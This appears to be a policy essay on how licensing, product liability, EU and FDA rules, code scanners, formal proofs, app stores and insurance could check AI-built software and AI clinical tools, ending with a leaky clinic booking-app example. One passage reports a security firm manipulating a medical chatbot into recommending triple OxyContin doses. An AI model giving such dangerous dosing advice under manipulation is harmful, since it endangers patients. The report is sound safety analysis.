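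Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles that class alone. This review is useful, but it can reliably detect only common mistakes. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the upper end of the 95 per cent range, or 3 divided by 250). A serious mistake that happened once in 1,000 renewals would have only a 22 per cent chance of appearing in the first 250. The doctors may also miss some of the errors that do appear, as participants did in every experiment with deliberately wrong AI advice.

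The company's main evidence at launch was that its AI had agreed with clinicians on the treatment plan in all but four of 500 urgent care cases (99.2 per cent). Agreement with doctors does not show that patients do better, and an urgent care visit differs from a renewal, where the main danger is a change that the patient does not mention. A better test would be to compare patients who used the AI with similar patients who waited for a doctor, and count missed doses, harmful drug combinations and hospital visits in both groups.

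In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending three times the usual dose of OxyContin. The same trick would not have produced a renewal in the pilot, which excludes opioids and relies on an existing prescription. But it suggests that the questions used to screen patients may work badly on someone who wants a particular answer.

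Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads to proper care only if the insurer can see how careful the insured person is. An insurer can rarely observe a doctor's thinking, but software can log every question, answer and decision, and an insurer could require access to those logs as a condition of cover. But an insurer has no past claims on which to base the first premiums, and one software error could produce hundreds of claims at once.

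The pilot drops the doctor's review of each renewal, which may have been brief anyway, but keeps several parts of a professional sign-off. The state's permission covers a named product and a fixed list of drugs, the company and its insurer are answerable, and a pharmacist still sees every prescription. The arrangement suits renewals because a qualified person has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

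### Licences for AI systems, licences for their builders

Some researchers want to make arrangements like Utah's a general rule. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues asked whether clinical AI should have its own licence, modelled on a clinician's, with an exam, a period of supervised practice and a limited range of permitted work. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and federal regulators had cleared it.

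A credential could work better for software than for people in one respect. Chan and Chen found that doctors vary so much that a licence reveals little about the individual who holds it, whereas every copy of an AI model is nearly the same, and examiners could test it on 100,000 cases. But the company can change the model the next day, so the licence would have to apply to one version. The exam would also have to include real users, because in the Oxford-led trial the models did far better on their own than when members of the public used them. The threat of losing the licence would deter only the company, not the model itself.

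In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes instead to license the people who build AI. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would develop technical standards for each field in which AI is used and police one another as doctors do. Courts could then hold engineers to those standards in malpractice suits. Engineers with a professional duty would also have grounds to refuse an employer who wanted to release an unsafe system.

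That last point is the proposal's main attraction, since it resembles responsible charge. In Merrimack Valley, no licensed engineer had to answer for the whole design. But the history of software licensing is discouraging. The ACM's task force objected that the field had no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical systems, and AI methods change even faster than software did in 2002. Hundreds of people may work on one model, so it is unclear who would sign for it. Even a careful engineer could not foresee what millions of users would ask, and nobody would review the answer Dela Torre received. A licence for builders would also do little about models that people download from abroad.

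Another group of reformers would narrow unauthorised practice law so that it only protects consumers. States would punish deception and harm instead of asking whether software practises law. The best example is an order that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalised against DoNotPay in early 2025. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. It had to pay $193,000 and stop making claims that it could not support. The commission's case concerned advertising, although MG+M describe the order as a ban on unauthorised practice.

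This approach keeps help available to people who cannot pay a lawyer, and it avoids most of the First Amendment problem because the state does not ban the advice. It also has historical support. Kalish cites an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court explained the limits on who may represent a litigant as protection against the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But consumer law would not have helped Nippon, the opponent of ChatGPT's user, and it would not help a neighbour whose wall is damaged by an AI-designed extension.

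| Approach | Screening for competence | Second look at each piece of work | Who answers for it | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilot | Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class | Only for early cases and those the AI passes on | Company and insurer | Pharmacist |
| Licence for the AI system | Exam and supervised trial | None, unless the licence requires it | Company that holds the licence | Only where someone checks for the licence |
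| Licence for the builders | Training and exam for engineers | None | Engineers and their employer | Before the product goes on sale |
| Consumer protection only | None in advance | None | Company, after deception or harm | None |

None of the general proposals restores the reviewer who checks the particular plan, brief or dose. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarises a proposal that tries to compensate for this. It would leave the algorithms unlicensed but require the organisations that develop or deploy them for professional purposes to test for accuracy, disclose limitations and conflicts of interest, keep records, arrange human oversight, and pay for foreseeable harm.

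Human oversight would do little if one employee had to monitor a million conversations. The duty to keep records is more practical, because it would let a court or regulator see the AI's answers to the user. In the bromide case, such a record could have shown the doctors ChatGPT's answers to their patient.

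## Checks attached to the product instead of the person

Licensing laws depend on who did the work. Other rules and tools apply to the finished product, so they can cover an AI-written program whether a professional or a layperson made it. Lawmakers and engineers designed most of these checks with companies in mind, and the checks often miss people who build something for their own use.

### Product liability in Europe

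Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often even if they were careful. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, counts software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, ending a long dispute. It also treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer.

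According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its version in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written from the viewpoint of a small business about to release its first app, reports that Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, which weakens the protection that AI companies get from disclaimers. Courts must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the case is too technical to prove in the usual way, the claimant need only show that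 a defect was likely. A company cannot use a contract to avoid liability, and it remains liable when a hacker exploits a flaw in its product.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover privacy violations or purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent (software that acts on a user's behalf) under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

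Information does not count as a product either. A file that controls a 3D printer does count, so a defective AI-made one could lead to a claim. A house plan that a builder reads probably could not. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot is software but its answers are information, so courts will have to decide which matters when one gives someone dangerous medical advice.

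### Free software and software for one's own use

The directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. It exempts free and open-source software only if the software is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Charging for the software ends the exemption, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt code into a commercial product, the company is liable for that code instead of the volunteer who wrote it.

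The scope of the exemption is still debated, according to heise's *Software providers beware*. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website would not be exempt.

Januschewsky also concludes that a business does not become a manufacturer by using software only internally. That is right for an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but too broad for a business that builds its own program. The directive counts someone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and the rules apply from the first use in the course of a commercial activity. A shop that writes its own stock control program could therefore be liable if the program injures a customer. Someone who writes a program to control the heating in their own home would not be, because no business is involved.

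No court has yet decided a claim against an AI company under these rules, and evidence from other products is mixed. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A vibe coder can also take more care, for example by asking for a security check. But the people whose data or health depends on the program usually cannot, so the aircraft result is a poor guide to harm to them.

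Liability also does little against a maker with no money. The directive does not make insurance compulsory. It lets member states compensate the victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to.

The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm caused by AI when somebody was at fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

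### Treating AI as a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often treated software as a service instead of a product. The Florida judge in the Character Technologies case declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The judge also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

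The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. It is aimed at AI companies and at businesses that alter or misuse their systems. Under ordinary state law, strict product liability applies to commercial sellers, so a hobbyist who gives away an app would usually be liable only for carelessness.

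### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates product security before anyone is harmed. It covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The manufacturer, which can be one person selling an app, must comply.

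The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists the later deadlines. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

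The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates. Most will assess their own products and attach the CE mark that EU law requires for sale, but some riskier products, such as firewalls, will need an outside assessment.

The Act leaves out much of what lay producers make. It generally excludes websites and standalone online services, and nearly all the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications. It also exempts open-source software published without a commercial purpose. The reporting duty is only three months old, so there is no evidence yet of fewer flaws or quicker fixes. The Act may strengthen liability claims, because a product that breaks one of its safety rules may be presumed defective under the product liability directive.

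### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Makers of many moderate-risk products must first show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the riskiest products need full approval. Because regulation depends on the maker's intended purpose, a general chatbot can answer medical questions without clearance if its company presents it as a general tool.

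In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative programs for clinics, including appointment schedules. Another covers some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exclusion relies on the professional to check the recommendations. No similar exclusion covers software that gives patients treatment advice, so an app that calculates insulin doses is normally a medical device even if an amateur made it with AI.

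People with diabetes were building their own automated insulin systems before today's AI coding tools existed. From about 2015 they published free instructions, and each user assembled their own copy because distributing a finished device would have required the FDA's permission. In 2019 the agency warned against unauthorised systems after one user received an insulin overdose. But in a 2022 trial with 97 participants, people using an open-source system spent 14 percentage points more of their time with blood sugar in the target range than people using an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. This is good evidence that software from outside the medical industry can help patients, although volunteers had tested and improved the code for years, and doctors supervised the trial.

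FDA authorisation does not catch every defect. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study did not compare these devices with similar ones that had skipped review, so it doesn't show how many defects the FDA's review prevented. Recalls are still useful because the regulator knows who made the product and can follow up after a failure, whereas nobody could recall an app that a stranger had passed around online.

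### Automated gates for code

Software can also do the checking. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a tool that scans a program just before publication and blocks it if it finds certain errors. Xie built it after Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March 2026. A packaging mistake had put a debugging file in the public release, and existing security scanners did not look for that error. VibeGuard therefore mainly looks for things that should not be in the release, such as private keys and passwords.

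Xie tested the tool on eight artificial projects. It blocked the seven with planted flaws and passed the clean one, and two of its 19 warnings were false alarms. Xie designed both the tool and the tests, and acknowledges that real projects would be harder. The tool does not check for broken access control, the most common flaw in the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited.

The researchers' own auditing method, in which an AI agent tests each suspected flaw with a harmless attack, suggests a better check. The researchers confirmed 92 per cent of the 1,287 warnings that remained after this test.

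A company such as Lovable could run this procedure on a private copy of each application before publishing it. The 200 audits took 128 hours of computing time, or about 39 minutes each. Auditing 11,000 new applications a day would take about 7,000 hours of computing daily. That is a lot of computing, but automating the audits would be easier than having 11,000 beginners each find a security expert. The company would also need people to investigate disputed warnings, and it would have to repeat the audit after each major change to an application.

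No general law requires a hosting company to run such a check. A lay producer will benefit only if the check is on by default, because someone who does not know about access control will not look for a scanner.

### What machine-checked proofs establish

A machine-checked proof can show that a program behaves properly on every input of a given kind, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Someone states the desired property in a formal language and writes a proof that the program has it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, so nobody has to take the AI's output on trust.

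Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

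The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured files. A vibe coder whose program uses these libraries benefits without knowing anything about proofs, if the project has adopted the fixes.

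Each proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. The Anthropic proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86. Both projects examined compiled machine code, so their proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct. They still depend on accurate descriptions of the processor and operating system, a limit that *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) stresses. Keles wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

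A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The statement to translate was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ, or 45. But the AI system's translation restricted x to whole numbers, and no whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so a checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

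Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in emphasising how much expertise it takes, but their evidence is persuasive. In one study they cite, the software accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements, though only 60.5 per cent faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

The property that matters for a booking application might be:

The application shows a record only to the visitor it belongs to or to authorised staff.

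An application could be proven never to crash and still show every patient's details to everyone. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, because the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, usually without triggering the failures that automated tools detect. Someone must make the rule explicit and decide, for example, whether parents can see their teenager's appointments. If asked, a receptionist may be able to answer that better than a programmer.

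### App stores, verified developers and signed builds

Apple reviews iPhone apps before they appear in its App Store. In 2024 it rejected about 1.9 million of the roughly 7.8 million submissions it reviewed. Apple doesn't require developers to have a programming credential, and its rules apply equally to AI-written apps. In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple had blocked updates to some apps that let people build software on their phones, under an existing rule against apps that download code to change what they do.

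App review is a real check, but it mainly covers the app on the phone, not the server that stores its data. In July 2025 the dating safety app Tea, then among the most popular in Apple's store, exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents, through badly secured online storage. There is no good evidence that AI caused the flaw, but an AI-built app with the same flaw could pass review.

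Under a plan Google announced in August 2025, apps on certified Android devices must come from a verified developer, even if users install them from outside Google's store. The requirement starts in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. Google compared it to an airport identity check, which is separate from screening the bags. Verification makes a lay developer easier to find after something goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the app is safe.

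Developers can sign programs digitally, as engineers can sign drawings. A provenance record also includes where a program came from, such as its source code and the system that built it. These records help against tampering but not against a trusted person who means harm. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A maintainer who had spent years gaining the project's trust had added it, and part of it was in the released package but not in the public source code. A provenance check might have exposed that mismatch, but a signature alone would have shown only that the release came from the maintainer.

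Reviewers could also use provenance to see which files an AI system wrote, as they could for whole changes with the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag. Xie notes that most workflows have no reliable record of this, and that a mode in Claude Code removes mentions of AI from the change history.

### Insurance for AI-caused losses

Insurance is the only one of these checks meant mainly to have money ready when a claim arrives. It can also encourage safety if insurers test a product and charge careful makers less. The startup AIUC tests AI agents against its own standard and helps companies insure them. In 2025, another firm, Armilla, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform badly. Such insurance is for businesses, and a person who publishes a free app is unlikely to buy it.

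Other insurers are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A small company could use AI to write its software and discover after an accident that its ordinary policy does not apply. Exclusions may also push companies to buy specialised cover, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect the AI system.

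Insurance against cyberattacks gives some reason for caution about AI insurance. Insurers can require security measures, but in a 2020 paper Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore identified market pressures that limit their influence. An insurer that asks many questions may lose customers to one that asks few. AI insurance is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces harm.

### How the mechanisms compare with a sign-off

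| Mechanism | Screening for competence | Second look | Who answers for the product | Gate | Who pays an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | None | None before harm | Manufacturer, sometimes importer or distributor | None | Those liable, if they have the money |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | Usually the maker's own assessment | Manufacturer | CE mark, from December 2027 | Nobody under the Act itself |
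| FDA rules on medical software | Maker's quality procedures | FDA, for riskier products | Manufacturer | Clearance or approval before sale | Nobody under these rules |
| Automated code gate | None | Scan of each release | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Yes, if the host enforces it | Nobody |
| Machine-checked proof | None | Complete for the stated property | Nobody | Only if a host or buyer requires it | Nobody |
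| App-store review | None | Brief check of the app | Registered developer | Yes, for the store's apps | Nobody under the store's rules |
| Verified developers and signatures | Identity only | None | Verified person or company | Yes, on devices that enforce it | Nobody, but victims know whom to sue |
| Insurance | Insurer's questions, if any | Insurer's tests, if any | Policyholder | Only where law or a customer requires cover | Insurer, up to the policy limit |

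A combination of measures could cover much of what a sign-off does. For example, a host could audit the program, a registry could identify its maker, and an insurer could pay for harm. No existing rule combines these measures for an application that a layperson publishes on the web.

### A booking application that leaks patient records

Suppose a receptionist at a small German clinic asks an AI system to build a website where patients can book appointments. The site stores each patient's name, phone number and reason for visiting. The receptionist tests it with a few bookings, and the clinic puts it online in January 2027. The AI system left out the check that a booking belongs to the person viewing it, so anyone who logs in can see another patient's booking by changing the booking number in the web address. A stranger uses this flaw to copy 3,000 records.

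VibeGuard would have passed this application if its packaging was clean and it contained no stray passwords. An AI audit with a test attack would probably have found the flaw, but the host did not run one. The server returned the wrong patient's details without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would still have held. An attempt to prove the privacy rule would have failed, but the receptionist would have had to think of the rule first. The receptionist could then have asked the AI system to enforce it.

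No app store reviewed the website, and Android's identity check does not cover websites. If the clinic had published a phone app instead, a reviewer with a single test account would probably have seen only that account's bookings. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because the clinic built an online service for its own use and did not sell a product. For an American clinic, the FDA's rules exclude appointment scheduling.

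The clinic probably counts as a manufacturer under the European Union's product liability directive, because it built the application and used it in its business. But the directive does not treat a privacy violation as compensable damage. A patient who developed a recognised psychological illness because of the leak might have a claim. The other patients would have no claim under the directive against either the clinic or the AI company.

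Data protection law fills this gap because it applies to whoever is responsible for the records, no matter who or what wrote the software. The clinic must normally report the leak to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it, and must tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Patients can also claim compensation. In a 2024 case about phone numbers taken from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data counts as damage in itself, and suggested that €100 could be appropriate. If all 3,000 patients received that much, the clinic would owe €300,000, and medical details might justify more.

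The clinic, not the receptionist, would normally be responsible. A cyber insurance policy might cover the claims, unless it excluded AI-written software or the clinic had not told the insurer about the application. In the United States, regulators can fine a clinic under the federal health privacy law, but patients cannot sue under it and would have to rely on state law.

A record of how the application was made would not have stopped the leak, but it could help afterwards. If it showed that the AI tool had left out the same check elsewhere, the host could warn other clinics.

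### Objections and replies

Rules for products can burden hobbyists more than large companies, which already employ lawyers and security staff. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, warned in 2025 that Google's requirement that developers verify their identity could end the project, because many volunteers would not register. Google later planned to let experienced users install unverified apps, and to offer a free account to students and hobbyists who share an app with a small number of devices. Europe's exemptions for non-commercial software give similar relief.

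The exemptions also exclude some harmful software, since a free app can expose medical records as easily as a paid one. A better response is to give the duty to the companies that supply the AI tools and hosting. For example, an AI company could build into its tools the request for production-ready code that worked best in Deng and colleagues' tests, at almost no cost to users. Auditing every application would cost more, and hobbyists would pay part of that through higher prices.

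Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are a harder case because the original provider may be abroad, unknown or exempt. Under European law, a company that builds such a model into a commercial product is responsible for the product, and an importer can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers appoint an American representative whom people could sue. None of these rules would reach an anonymous person who posts a free model.

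Checks at the point of use can still work in that case. A hosting company can audit an application, and a permit office can examine a plan, without knowing which model produced it. But product rules can do little about someone who runs a free model at home to change their own medicine, because there may be no company to sue and no check to pass.

The third common objection is that an automated test catches only what its designers thought of. After researchers exposed weak database rules in applications built with Lovable, the company offered a security scan. Matt Palmer, one of the researchers, objected that the scan checked whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. Someone who saw a clean result could reasonably but wrongly think their users' data was safe.

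Human reviewers also miss problems, especially omissions, but the designers of an automated check can improve it after each failure and apply the improved version to every later application. Lovable could have added a test that logged in as one user and tried to read another's data. An AI auditor can also look for problems that no one listed in advance, and Anthropic found that the simplest of four ways of using AI to find logic bugs worked best. The auditor still needs a description of what the application should do, and the lay producer may be the only person who can give it.
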